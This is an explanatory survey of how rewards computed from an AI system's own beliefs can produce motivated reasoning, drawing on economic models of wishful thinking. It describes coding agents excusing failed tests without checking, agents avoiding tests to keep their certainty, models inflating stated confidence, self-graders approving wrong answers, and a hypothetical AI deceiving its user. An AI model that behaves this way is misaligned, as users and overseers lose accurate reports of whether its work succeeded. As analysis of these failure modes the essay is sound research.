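# Motivated reasoning in AI systems rewarded for their own beliefs

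## What it means for an AI system's reward to depend on its beliefs

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion because the reasoner benefits from reaching it, not because the evidence supports it. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and economists have modelled people who gain directly from what they believe. The same problem can arise in an AI system when its developers train it on a belief-based reward, which is computed wholly or partly from the system's own beliefs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains a practical reason to try this: answer keys and human judgments grow more expensive as tasks get harder, while a model's own confidence is available for any question.

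A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands. Suppose its reward rises with its certainty that the program it has just written works. The agent can run the tests, skip them and stay as certain as it was, or persuade itself that the program works. For instance, after a test fails, it could write a paragraph on why the failure has nothing to do with its program.

Coding agents can blame failed tests on unrelated or existing problems without checking. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in stages and scored each stage with hidden tests. In 367 stages, the agent's own last test failed. The agent attributed 321 of these failures to something unrelated or already present, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases. Some of these explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that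 ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour anyway. The study does not link the habit to any particular reward, because it tested finished agents and did not vary their training.

### Reward, policy and belief

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its outputs. In one widely used version, the model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm weights each attempt by how its score compares with the group's average. The score applies to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as well as to the answer itself. Yang and colleagues treat the two together as a single action. Training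 therefore reinforces the reasoning that came before a high-scoring answer, whether or not that reasoning was sound.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, its policy gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, so lower entropy means the model is more certain about the next token. Two equally likely options have an entropy of one bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits.

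A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model reports a confidence of 0.9, roughly nine in ten of those answers are right (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026). Coding agents have been poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that a finished piece of code solved its task, over 100 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, and 22% worked.

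"Belief" here means the probability that a system assigns to a claim, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. A researcher can estimate it from the model's output probabilities, the confidence it states in words, or its choices, and these estimates can disagree. Output probabilities apply to tokens, so a model can assign a very high probability to its next word while having little evidence that the sentence is true. Stated confidence does refer to the claim, but the model generates it the same way as its other text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that models trained to state their confidence end up using only a few values, which they give to right and wrong answers alike.

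In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models report match the decisions they make. They described a patient to a model and asked how likely a disease was. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. If the reported probability reflects all the information the model uses to judge whether a patient is ill, then among patients with the same reported probability, the model's decisions should not help predict who has the disease. The decisions should also shift towards those better suited to a sick patient as the reported probability rises. Nobody knows how much weight the model gives to avoiding a wrong diagnosis, but neither requirement depends on it.

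The researchers ran four models from 2025 on four medical tasks. All sixteen combinations failed the first requirement, so the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the reported probabilities lacked. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only by roughly 5 to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. One combination clearly violated the second requirement. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still satisfy both requirements, so a pass would not have proved much. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. Even weak models' choices vary as if one underlying degree of belief drove them. The threshold at which these models act shifts with the wording of the task, but this effect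 largely disappears in the strongest models.

A developer who bases rewards on an AI system's beliefs has to choose what counts as a belief. If the reward depends on stated confidence, training can push the coding agent's stated confidence to 99% while the agent keeps making backups as if it expected trouble.

### Four kinds of belief-based reward

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards that a model can generate from its own outputs into rewards for certainty and rewards for agreement among its answers. Two further kinds are rewards based on the model's stated confidence and rewards based on its grading of its own outputs.

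A reward for the certainty of the output distribution depends only on token probabilities. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four such measures for writing code. One of them, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and the model's next-token probabilities. With a reward like this, the coding agent scores well if it is confident in the tokens it writes, whether or not the program runs.

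*Conf-Profile* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to infer the age, occupation and other attributes of a video platform's users without labelled answers, using a reward that depended on stated confidence. A guess gained a weight *w* if it matched a vote among the model's own attempts and lost *w* if it didn't, and *w* grew with confidence. If a guess matches the vote with probability *q*, its average reward is *w*(2*q* − 1), so whenever *q* is above one half, the largest weight gives the highest average reward, however weak the evidence. When the model supplied its own confidence during training, it learned to inflate it. Keeping only its most confident answers then raised precision (the share of its guesses that were right) from 61.4% to just 61.9%. With confidence scores frozen before training, the same filter raised precision from 64.8% to 77.1%.

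A majority-vote reward goes to the answer that the model gives most often over several attempts. If the coding agent considers whether its program can handle an empty file sixteen times, and concludes that it can eleven times, each of those eleven attempts gets the reward. Jin and colleagues note that whole programs are harder to vote on, because two programs can do the same thing with different code.

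In self-grading, the model judges its own work and its verdict becomes the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models this way on school mathematics problems, with the models' written reasoning suppressed, and compared the verdicts with an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at 0.20.

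The other kind of reward depends on facts outside the agent, such as the results of a hidden test suite, an answer key, a proof checker or the result of a game. Being more certain doesn't raise the coding agent's score on a hidden test. An agent can exploit a badly written test, but that is a different failure. The source of the evidence matters, and a check that the agent chooses and runs itself is closer to self-grading than it looks. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages.

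A reward can also depend on a model's confidence without giving the model an incentive to overstate it. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's stated confidence against whether its answer was correct, using a formula whose expected value is highest when the stated probability equals the true probability that the answer is correct.

### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

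*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard psychological account. Kunda defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Some people want an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be, and they tend to think harder. For example, people who expect to have to justify their judgments rely less on first impressions. Others have a directional goal, which means they want to reach a particular conclusion. A student who wants to expect academic success recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may construct a theory of why people with the student's own personality do well. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they do not notice that their goal has influenced their search for one.

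The account carries over to AI if a reward replaces the wish, with two adjustments. First, it has to cover the choice of what information to look at. Kunda mostly leaves out studies of this choice, but a coding agent can protect its certainty as effectively by skipping the tests as by explaining away a failure. Second, the reward may not favour a particular conclusion. The coding agent in the example gains from concluding that its program works, but a reward for low entropy discourages only doubt, and is just as high when the agent is certain that the program is broken. Kunda mentions a human parallel from the work of the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, in which people under time pressure seem to develop a need to reach a conclusion, whatever it may be.

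Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for or favour evidence that agrees with a current belief, whether or not anything is gained by it. The online essay *Motivated Reasoning as Bias* distinguishes it from motivated reasoning using Peter Wason's 2-4-6 experiment, in which people try to discover a hidden rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey. They mostly propose further triples that fit their first guess, though they have no stake in that guess. A commenter on the essay prefers to describe a spectrum between wanting the truth and wanting an outcome. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar pattern in code-reviewing agents, which were not rewarded for giving high estimates of a patch's correctness. The agents noted a patch's good features and rarely tried to break it. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a patch that later failed an 85% chance of being correct, while one told to hunt for bugs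 gave it 25%.

A system that lies to others changes its report but not its belief. A coding agent that says it is 99% confident but acts as if it were 60% confident is misreporting, and researchers can sometimes catch this by comparing its statements with its choices. Honest error is harder to rule out. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation, because people found flattering conclusions more plausible given what they already believed. The 321 excuses that Wang and colleagues counted could have the same explanation. But researchers can test this more cleanly in AI systems than psychologists could in people, by training two copies of a model that differ only in the reward and checking whether the reward increases the number of excuses.

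### Why reward might corrupt belief

Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a mechanism for motivated reasoning in humans. Someone who visits lion country and gets mauled should become less inclined to make such plans, and reinforcement teaches this well. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If reinforcement trained the visual cortex in the same way, the cortex would learn not to recognise lions, and the next lion would eat the person. Alexander concludes that reinforcement improves the parts of the brain that choose actions but would damage the parts that work out what is true, so the latter presumably learn by other means.

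Some activities are both actions and ways of finding something out, such as turning one's head to check whether a yellowish blob is a lion, or opening the budgeting program when one suspects unpaid taxes. Alexander guesses that thinking about taxes or politics runs partly on machinery that reward can train. Such thinking cannot be wholly trainable, or people would come to believe their taxes were done and no letter could convince them otherwise. But if reward could train even a small part of it, that would be enough to teach people not to check.

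The best reply in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* came from a commenter called Fox. Reinforcement learning compares actions given the current situation. If there is a lion, running is better than staying, but nobody can choose well between them without knowing about the lion. A learner that maximises its total reward should therefore seek true beliefs, including unpleasant ones. Fox suspects that people who leave letters from the tax office unopened learn normally but have a broken reward signal, so the pain of opening the letter really does outweigh what they expect to gain. Another commenter asked how AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, got over the fear of looking into the hidden parts of the map. By Fox's argument, it learned to scout because scouting helps to win and it was rewarded for winning.

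Alexander was not fully persuaded that eventual consequences are what keep perception accurate. Suppose someone buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good, a red one feels bad, and misreading the arrow has no later consequences. Yet nobody starts seeing red arrows as green. Something else must be protecting perception. Perhaps any change large enough to make a red arrow look green would also ruin the rest of a person's eyesight.

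For AI systems, the two sides are closer than they seem. Fox's defence of reinforcement learning assumes a reward that depends on the state of the world, and a reward that depends on beliefs is the broken signal that Fox blames for the unopened letters. The coding agent is in the Bitcoin holder's position, with its reward attached to the arrow itself. It also lacks the protection that Alexander supposes people have, because its reasoning is part of the action that training reinforces. Distorted reasoning might still spoil its work elsewhere, but that limits the distortion only if some other part of the reward depends on the quality of the work.

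### Three routes to a higher reward

One way the coding agent can raise its reward without writing better programs is to avoid evidence by not running the tests. Economists have studied this kind of avoidance closely in models of people who benefit from holding certain beliefs. It does not always raise the agent's reward, because a passing test would also have increased the agent's certainty.

The system can also change how it weighs evidence. For example, it may run tests, see a failure, and use its chain of thought to attribute the failure to something other than its own work. Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning, the need for a presentable justification, may be weak for a system that can easily produce fluent justifications.

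The agent can also change what it has to be certain about. It might write a trivial program, or claim only that the program compiles. The models that Jin and colleagues trained on certainty drifted towards much shorter answers, which are easier to be certain about. The agent need not hold any false beliefs to do this. The program does compile, so comparing the agent's confidence with its accuracy would not reveal a problem.

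## Economic models of people who gain from what they believe

In standard economic theory, beliefs matter only because they guide choices. People care about outcomes and weight each one by its probability, so a wrong probability can only lead to a worse choice. Molnar and Loewenstein, in *Thoughts and Players*, trace an older view to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who listed memory, imagination and expectation among the sources of pleasure and pain. Several economists have since returned to this view. They use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or distress that a person feels now from expecting a future outcome. Anticipatory utility gives people a reason for optimism that is unrelated to the evidence, so a model that includes it has to explain why they don't simply believe that everything will go perfectly.

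### Fear, pride and willpower

George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982) modeled a worker who takes a job in a hazardous industry. Fear of an accident is unpleasant, so the worker gains from believing that the job is safe, but may then decide to do without safety equipment. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) describes the worker as using the true probability of an accident to weigh the relief from fear against the harm the later mistake could do, and then acting on the comfortable belief. Molnar and Loewenstein stress that these workers are rational and perfectly informed, and may still go without protection.

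In an earlier paper, Caplin and Leahy (2001) modelled anxiety, suspense, hope and fear as responses to future risks. They studied how these feelings affect what people do, not how people choose their beliefs. Their model may help explain why people change their plans as time passes and why they overreact to small probabilities, according to Molnar and Loewenstein.

In Botond Kőszegi's model of ego utility (2006), people enjoy thinking well of themselves. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, notes that they nevertheless update by Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence according to how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true. Under Bayes' rule, a person's updated belief, averaged over everything the evidence might show, equals their prior belief (the martingale property). People in the model therefore can't expect updating to raise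 their opinion of themselves, though they can still choose what to find out.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) start from a different motive for confidence, that it can make up for weak willpower. Suppose a task costs 1 unit of effort and has a one-half chance of bringing a benefit of 3. In advance, the task seems worth doing because its expected benefit is 1.5. But when the time comes, the person counts future benefits at half their value, so the expected benefit seems to be only 0.75 and they don't start. They would start if they believed the chance of success was at least two thirds. So when planning, the person gains from being overconfident later, even though their payoff depends only on effort and results.

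Caplin and Leahy credit Bénabou and Tirole's 2016 survey with dividing the field between beliefs that people value directly and beliefs that help them act. In the willpower model, distorted beliefs can benefit people even without any reward for the beliefs themselves. But this requires a conflict between what a person wants when planning and what they want when acting. Without that conflict, accurate beliefs lead to the best actions.

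### Why a little optimism costs almost nothing

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) ask which beliefs would make a person happiest over a whole life. Happiness in each period depends partly on what the person expects later, so optimism raises it. But optimism also leads to worse decisions, because people act on their beliefs. The best beliefs are those that give the highest average happiness, calculated with the true probabilities. The person doesn't know about this calculation. They start life with the resulting beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule, and choose what seems best. They cannot believe in something impossible, so they can be sure of winning a lottery only if they have a ticket.

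A simple investment shows how the trade-off works. A project succeeds with true probability π. Someone who invests an amount *x* pays a cost of *x*²/2 and receives *x* if the project succeeds. If they believe that the probability of success is *q*, they expect to gain *qx* − *x*²/2, which is highest when *x* = *q*. They therefore invest *q* and look forward to a gain of *q*²/2. What they really gain, on average, is π*q* − *q*²/2. If anticipation counts with weight *a*, the best belief maximises

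*a*·*q*²/2 + π*q* − *q*²/2.

For any *a* below 1, the maximum is at *q* = π/(1 − *a*), or at *q* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With π = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, the best belief is 0.625. The gain the investor looks forward to rises from 0.125 to 0.195, while the real gain falls only from 0.125 to 0.117.

Some optimism is better than none whenever anticipation counts at all. An investor with accurate beliefs is already investing the best amount, and small changes near that amount barely reduce the real gain. The loss from a wrong belief is (*q* − π)²/2, so a belief of 0.51 instead of 0.50 reduces the gain by 0.00005. The value of anticipation is not at its maximum there, and the same change adds about 0.001 to its weighted value, twenty times as much. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the benefit as first-order and the loss as second-order.

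The distortion can also be large. At *a* = 0.5, the same investor becomes certain of success, invests 1, and gains nothing on average. For a project with a 30% chance of success and *a* = 0.7, the best belief is again certainty, and the investor loses 0.2 on average. Brunnermeier and Parker give anticipation and outcome equal weight, which in this example would make the investor certain of any project with any chance of success. The investor in their own model stops short of certainty, because an extra unit of money is infinitely valuable to someone who would otherwise have nothing to live on. The size of the distortion thus depends on how bad the worst mistakes are. If no decision depends on the belief, nothing limits the distortion. Brunnermeier and Parker point to experiments in which people are particularly optimistic when their stated probabilities don't affect their earnings.

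In one model, an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. When the risky asset has a positive expected return, the investor either buys more of it than someone with accurate beliefs would or bets against it. When it resembles a lottery ticket, with a small chance of a very large return, the investor may buy it even though it loses money on average.

Investors may bet against a good asset because they enjoy expecting a profit, whichever bet produces it. Brunnermeier and Parker model a market in which identical people can buy or bet against an asset that does well with probability 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of them believe that this probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe that it is 0.38 and bet on its fall. Nobody holds the accurate belief, and the two groups are equally happy.

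### When distortion itself has a cost

Caplin and Leahy object that the person in Brunnermeier and Parker's model uses the true probabilities to choose beliefs and distorted ones to choose actions. Someone who chose beliefs this way every day would have to keep switching between objectivity and optimism. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the problem by fixing beliefs once, at the start of life. Caplin and Leahy instead leave out the harm done by bad decisions and assume that it is hard to believe what the evidence plainly contradicts.

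They measure this difficulty by the KL divergence of the chosen belief from the belief of an objective observer. Write *p*(*s*) for the observer's probability of a state of the world *s*, *q*(*s*) for the person's own, and *u*(*s*) for how good that state would be. The person chooses *q* to maximise

Σ *q*(*s*)*u*(*s*) − (1/θ) Σ *q*(*s*) ln[*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)].

The number θ says how easily the person can distort a belief. At zero no distortion is possible, and at infinity the person can believe anything. At the maximum, a little probability moved from one state to another must bring no net gain, which means that ln[*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)] has to equal θ*u*(*s*) plus a constant. Hence

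*q*(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*)·exp(θ*u*(*s*)),

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. A formula of the same form describes what reinforcement learning does to a model's policy.

Caplin and Leahy apply this to procrastination. Someone can do a chore today and lose 1 unit of utility, or put it off. If they turn out to be free tomorrow, they will lose 0.5, and if they are busy, they will have to do it later and lose 2. The two are equally likely, so the average loss from delay is 1.25 and an objective person acts today. With θ = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of being free by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 82%. The person now expects to lose 0.77 by delaying. Distorting the belief takes away about another 0.22, which brings the total loss to 0.992. This is slightly less than the loss of 1 from acting today, so the person puts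 the chore off.

The tilt is strongest when the evidence leaves the outcome uncertain. The same factor of 4.5 raises a probability of 1% only to 4.3%, and one of 99% only to 99.8%. A probability of zero stays at zero. Otherwise, some tilt remains however small θ is, because the KL divergence is flat around the accurate belief, like the loss from bad decisions in the investment example.

In a second version of the model, people distort what a piece of evidence means and then apply Bayes' rule correctly to their own reading of it. They put more effort into distorting evidence about states they already consider likely, which can look like confirmation bias. Two people who start with different beliefs can disagree more after seeing the same evidence.

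Models with other costs of distortion predict different beliefs. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2025) assume that a person can multiply the probability of any state by up to a fixed factor at no cost, but no further. Such a person gives the worst outcomes a probability of zero, which never happens with a KL cost. If the factor is two, the procrastinator can be certain of being free tomorrow.

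*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) also uses the KL divergence, but measures it from the person's previous belief. Changing one's mind is then penalised even when the new belief is correct, and the paper's simulations reproduce confirmation bias and polarisation. A KL penalty therefore keeps beliefs accurate only if it is measured from an accurate belief. Caplin and Leahy allow for this by suggesting that the objective observer could stand for mainstream opinion, which may be wrong.

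*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) uses the KL model to predict that people choosing between two actions will lean towards the one with the higher possible payoff and more variable payoffs, if one action has both. Skipping a preventive treatment is such an action, since the person loses nothing if the illness turns out to be mild. Augias and Barreto offer this as a reason why health campaigns that only provide information often achieve little, while sellers of risky investments find willing listeners.

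### A game between an earlier and a later self

In Bénabou and Tirole's willpower model, an earlier self can also suppress the memory of bad news before a later self has to act. Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich (2020) use a similar game between two selves to explain the "meat paradox", the fact that many people care about animals and eat a lot of meat. The person in the model values meat, animal welfare and reliable knowledge. An earlier self learns how farms treat animals and decides what to tell a later self, who forms a belief from this message alone and then goes shopping. Both selves have the same preferences, but the pleasure or guilt they get from animal welfare depends on what the later self believes, so the earlier self may report that the animals are fine when they are not. People who love both meat and animals have the strongest reason to deceive themselves.

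The later self knows that the earlier self sometimes lies. Suppose the news is bad half the time, and the earlier self reports half of the bad news as good. The later self then receives good news 75% of the time, but only two thirds of it is true, so they believe it with a probability of two thirds. This protects the person from some bad news, but it also makes them doubt good news that they would otherwise have believed completely. On average, the later self's belief that the animals are fine is still 50%, as the martingale property requires. Self-deception of this kind can make a person feel better on bad days without making them more optimistic overall.

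An essay that won a prize for applying economic theory to AI alignment applies this game to AI in two ways. The earlier self can be an AI system that informs a human, who then acts. Or both selves can be parts of one AI system, with one part processing the data and the other making decisions. The essay concludes that shared goals do not guarantee honesty, so an AI system's goal should include a penalty for deception large enough that the system never gains from another lie.

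The phrase "one more lie" is important because the effect of a penalty depends on how much it rises with each small increase in distortion. Suppose the investor in the earlier example also faces a penalty of *k*(*q* − π)²/2 for distorting the belief, which grows slowly at first. The best belief becomes π(1 + *k*)/(1 + *k* − *a*). With π = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, the belief falls from 0.625 without the penalty to 0.556 when *k* = 1 and to 0.510 when *k* = 9. It never reaches 0.5, because the penalty for a very small distortion is less than the benefit. A penalty proportional to the distortion can keep the belief at 0.5. In this example, it has to be at least 0.1 per unit of probability, which is the rate at which the investor starts to benefit from optimism.

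So the proposal works mathematically, provided that the penalty deters even the first small lie. It is harder to apply, because a developer has to compare the information one part of the system had with what it passed on, and penalizing the lies the developer can detect also rewards the system for lies that are hard to detect. If the developer catches only one lie in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain from lying. The penalty also does not stop a system from avoiding bad news. A coding agent that does not run its tests has no failure to hide, and a heavier penalty for lying strengthens the incentive not to run them.

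According to the essay, even an AI system with exactly the same values as its user might deceive that user. This holds only if those values are partly about beliefs. If both selves cared only about how the animals really live, the earlier self would have no reason to lie, because the later self would use accurate news to make the choice they both prefer. The deception comes from a reward that depends on what the later self believes, and a developer who can remove that dependence does not need to weigh the harm of the lies it causes.

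### What experiments on people have found

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 1,714 participants, that tested whether people distort their beliefs to reduce anxiety. In the first, a striped pattern appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants earned money for correctly saying whether it tilted left or right. One direction carried a threat. If the pattern actually tilted that way, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, so participants did best by answering accurately. The researchers switched the threatening direction between trials, so a general preference for answering "left" could not explain the results. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money.

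Over the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.0% of the harmless patterns and 69.7% of the threatening ones, according to the working paper of the same title (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022). The gap ranged from about 4 percentage points with shocks to 17 points in the first experiment with money. It was larger when the patterns were hard to tell apart. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and between 2 and 3 points for the others. Participants in that experiment also stated their confidence, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and their stated beliefs shifted by a similar amount.

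This fits Caplin and Leahy's prediction that unclear evidence makes distortion easier. Another result fits the models less well. In their fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the money as either a loss or a gain. People again thought wishfully about losses, but they were pessimistic about gains. They showed no sign of looking forward to a profit, as the investor in Brunnermeier and Parker's model does. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that the difference between losses and gains explains why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly used gains, had mixed results.

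Economists also disagree about what limits wishful thinking. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that it is the harm from bad decisions, while Caplin and Leahy argue that it is the difficulty of believing something that the evidence contradicts. If Brunnermeier and Parker are right, people should become more accurate when they are paid more for accuracy. Coutts (2019) tried to separate the two explanations in *Testing models of belief bias* by varying both the prizes that depended on an event and the payments for judging its probability correctly. Higher payments for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking. Augias and Barreto take this as evidence that the limit is psychological. The evidence is weak, though, because Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks.

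Engelmann and colleagues put both costs into one formula. They predict a bias of 2*D*/(*M* + 2λ), where *D* is the strength of the dread, *M* is the prize for accuracy and λ is the psychological cost of distortion. A higher prize should therefore reduce the bias. In their first three experiments, they made the prize between 20 and 200 times larger. Participants took longer to answer and, where asked, reported concentrating harder, but the bias did not shrink. The formula could explain this if λ were much larger than *M*. But raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, which made participants more anxious and should have increased *D*, did not significantly increase the bias either. The bias looks more like a habit that does not respond to the stakes than the result of a calculation.

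Their fourth experiment shows when payment can help. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which let them find the right answer by counting. About 40% of them counted more often when the prize was higher, and only these people became more accurate and less wishful. Payment helped by getting them to collect better evidence, which left less room for distortion. People could not do this with the briefly flashed patterns used earlier.

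Memory may work differently. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Florian Zimmermann (2020) found that incentives can reduce motivated errors in how people remember feedback about themselves. They also list several studies with contrary findings, including one in which payments of up to $50 for accuracy did not correct football fans' optimism about their own team.

### Which assumptions carry over to a trained AI system

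Economists have to argue that people gain from their beliefs, whereas an AI model gains from its beliefs by design if its developer computes a reward from its confidence. Salonia points out that people's choices reflect their tastes and beliefs together, which makes it hard to test the economic theories against each other. The AI developer at least knows the reward formula, though the model's beliefs are still difficult to measure.

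Brunnermeier and Parker's divided person seemed artificial to Caplin and Leahy, but it describes training quite well. The training algorithm scores many attempts at real tasks, so its updates reflect how often things actually happen. The model then acts on whatever beliefs training has left it with, which can be distorted without the model recognising or intending it. But the person in the economic model goes straight to the best belief, while training moves in small steps and may stop at a belief that is only better than similar ones. In experiments, people's bias hardly responded to the size of the stakes, but this offers little reassurance about AI systems because training works by responding to differences in reward.

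The limits on distortion apply less well to AI systems. Bad decisions lower the reward only if part of it depends on results. Otherwise, the investment formula contains only anticipation, and the best belief is certainty, whatever the true probability. An AI system also has no natural counterpart to the psychological cost. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this resembles Hyland and Albarracin's cost more than Caplin and Leahy's. If the starting model was confidently wrong, the penalty helps keep the trained model wrong.

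Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that people act on the same beliefs they enjoy holding. An optimist who expects to be rich spends accordingly and ends up worse off. A language model's decisions can be inconsistent with its stated probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues found in their medical tests. An AI investor could therefore state that success was certain, collect the reward for saying so, and still invest 0.5. Its real gain would stay at 0.125, so a reward for results would not discourage the overstatement.

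Finally, the people in these models want a particular outcome, such as a safe job or a profitable investment. A reward for low entropy favours no outcome, so it provides no *u*(*s*) for Caplin and Leahy's formula. The closest parallel is Brunnermeier and Parker's market, where identical people with the same evidence settle on opposite beliefs because either belief can make them happy. The belief a coding agent with such a reward settles on could depend on which one it favoured when training began.

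## When a belief-based reward leads an agent to seek or avoid evidence

The investor in Brunnermeier and Parker's model holds a distorted belief from the start. An agent can also influence its beliefs by choosing what to find out. For example, a coding agent that has finished a program can choose whether to test it. If its reward depends on its beliefs, testing is a gamble, because a pass will raise its confidence in the program and a failure will lower it. Whether testing raises the agent's expected reward depends on how the reward changes with confidence and on whether its initial confidence was accurate.

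### The value of looking

Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to a claim, such as "this program works", and let *f*(*p*) be its reward for holding that belief. After the test, its probability will be *p*′. The agent doesn't yet know what *p*′ will be, but it can average over the possible results. The value of looking is

E[*f*(*p*′)] − *f*(*p*),

where E stands for that average.

An agent that follows Bayes' rule expects *p*′ to equal *p* on average (the martingale property). It expects the test only to spread out its confidence, with higher values after a pass and lower ones after a failure.

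Suppose an agent assigns probability *p* = 0.5 to a claim and can run a perfect test, which will move *p* to either 0 or 1. If the reward is *p*², the agent gets 0.25 without the test and an average of 0.5 with it, so it gains by testing. If the reward is √*p*, it gets 0.71 without the test and an average of 0.5 with it, so it loses by testing. If the reward is *p*, it averages 0.5 either way.

The difference comes from the shape of the reward. The graph of *p*² is convex, meaning it bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the graph. The average reward after the test lies on that line, and the reward for not looking lies on the graph below, so looking gives the higher reward on average. The graph of √*p* is concave, meaning it bends downwards, so the line lies below the graph and not looking gives the higher reward. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory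 feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, note that this is a version of a familiar result about money. People whose enjoyment of wealth is concave turn down fair bets, and a test is a fair bet on one's own belief.

Most rewards for certainty are convex in the agent's probabilities. Suppose an agent is 70% sure its program works, is rewarded for low entropy, and can run a test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Its belief now has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A pass would raise its confidence to 90% and reduce the entropy to 0.46 bits. A failure would lower its confidence to 37% and raise the entropy to 0.95 bits. Passes are more likely, and the average entropy after the test is 0.65 bits. So a calibrated agent with this reward seeks evidence, even though some of the evidence will make it less certain.

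The incentive to seek evidence can be weak. If the reward is the probability of whichever answer the agent favours, a test has value only when it might change the favourite. At 90% confidence, a test with 70% accuracy can raise the agent to 95% or lower it to 79%, and these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, average 90%. The agent expects to gain nothing, so it will skip the test if running it carries any penalty.

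### Confidence in one claim and certainty about any answer

A developer might reward confidence in one fixed claim, or certainty about whatever answer the agent reaches. These rewards can have opposite effects even when the formula looks the same. Suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of a probability, a common way to score language models. As before, the agent is 70% sure that its program works, and the test is 80% accurate.

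If the reward always uses the probability of "the program works", the agent gets −0.36 without the test and an average of −0.44 with it. A failure lowers the reward so much that the agent prefers not to run the test. If the agent can switch its answer to "the program is broken" after a failure and get the reward for that answer instead, the average with the test is −0.24, so the agent prefers to run it.

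An agent rewarded for believing a fixed claim does not always avoid evidence, as the reward *p*² shows. But an agent that can collect the reward for either answer has less to lose from evidence against its current belief, and a perfect test gives it the highest possible reward whatever the result.

### Machines designed to want information

Engineers have deliberately used convex rewards. They often model an agent that can't see the whole state of its world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions based on them. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the state and the action. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, points out that such a reward is linear in the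 agent's belief. Certainty therefore brings no reward in itself, and evidence is valuable only if it improves a later action.

In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues argued that some tasks need a reward that depends on the agent's belief. An agent looking for a hidden object can know where it is without ever seeing it, because it has searched everywhere else. A reward for low entropy in the agent's belief would count this success, which a reward for seeing the object would miss. They proved that if the reward is convex in the agent's belief, then the best total reward it can expect over any number of steps is also convex, so free evidence never lowers the total reward it can expect.

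They also considered the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-designed task should reward the final result. They answered that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. In surveillance, for instance, nobody knows beforehand what the agent will discover or how anyone should respond.

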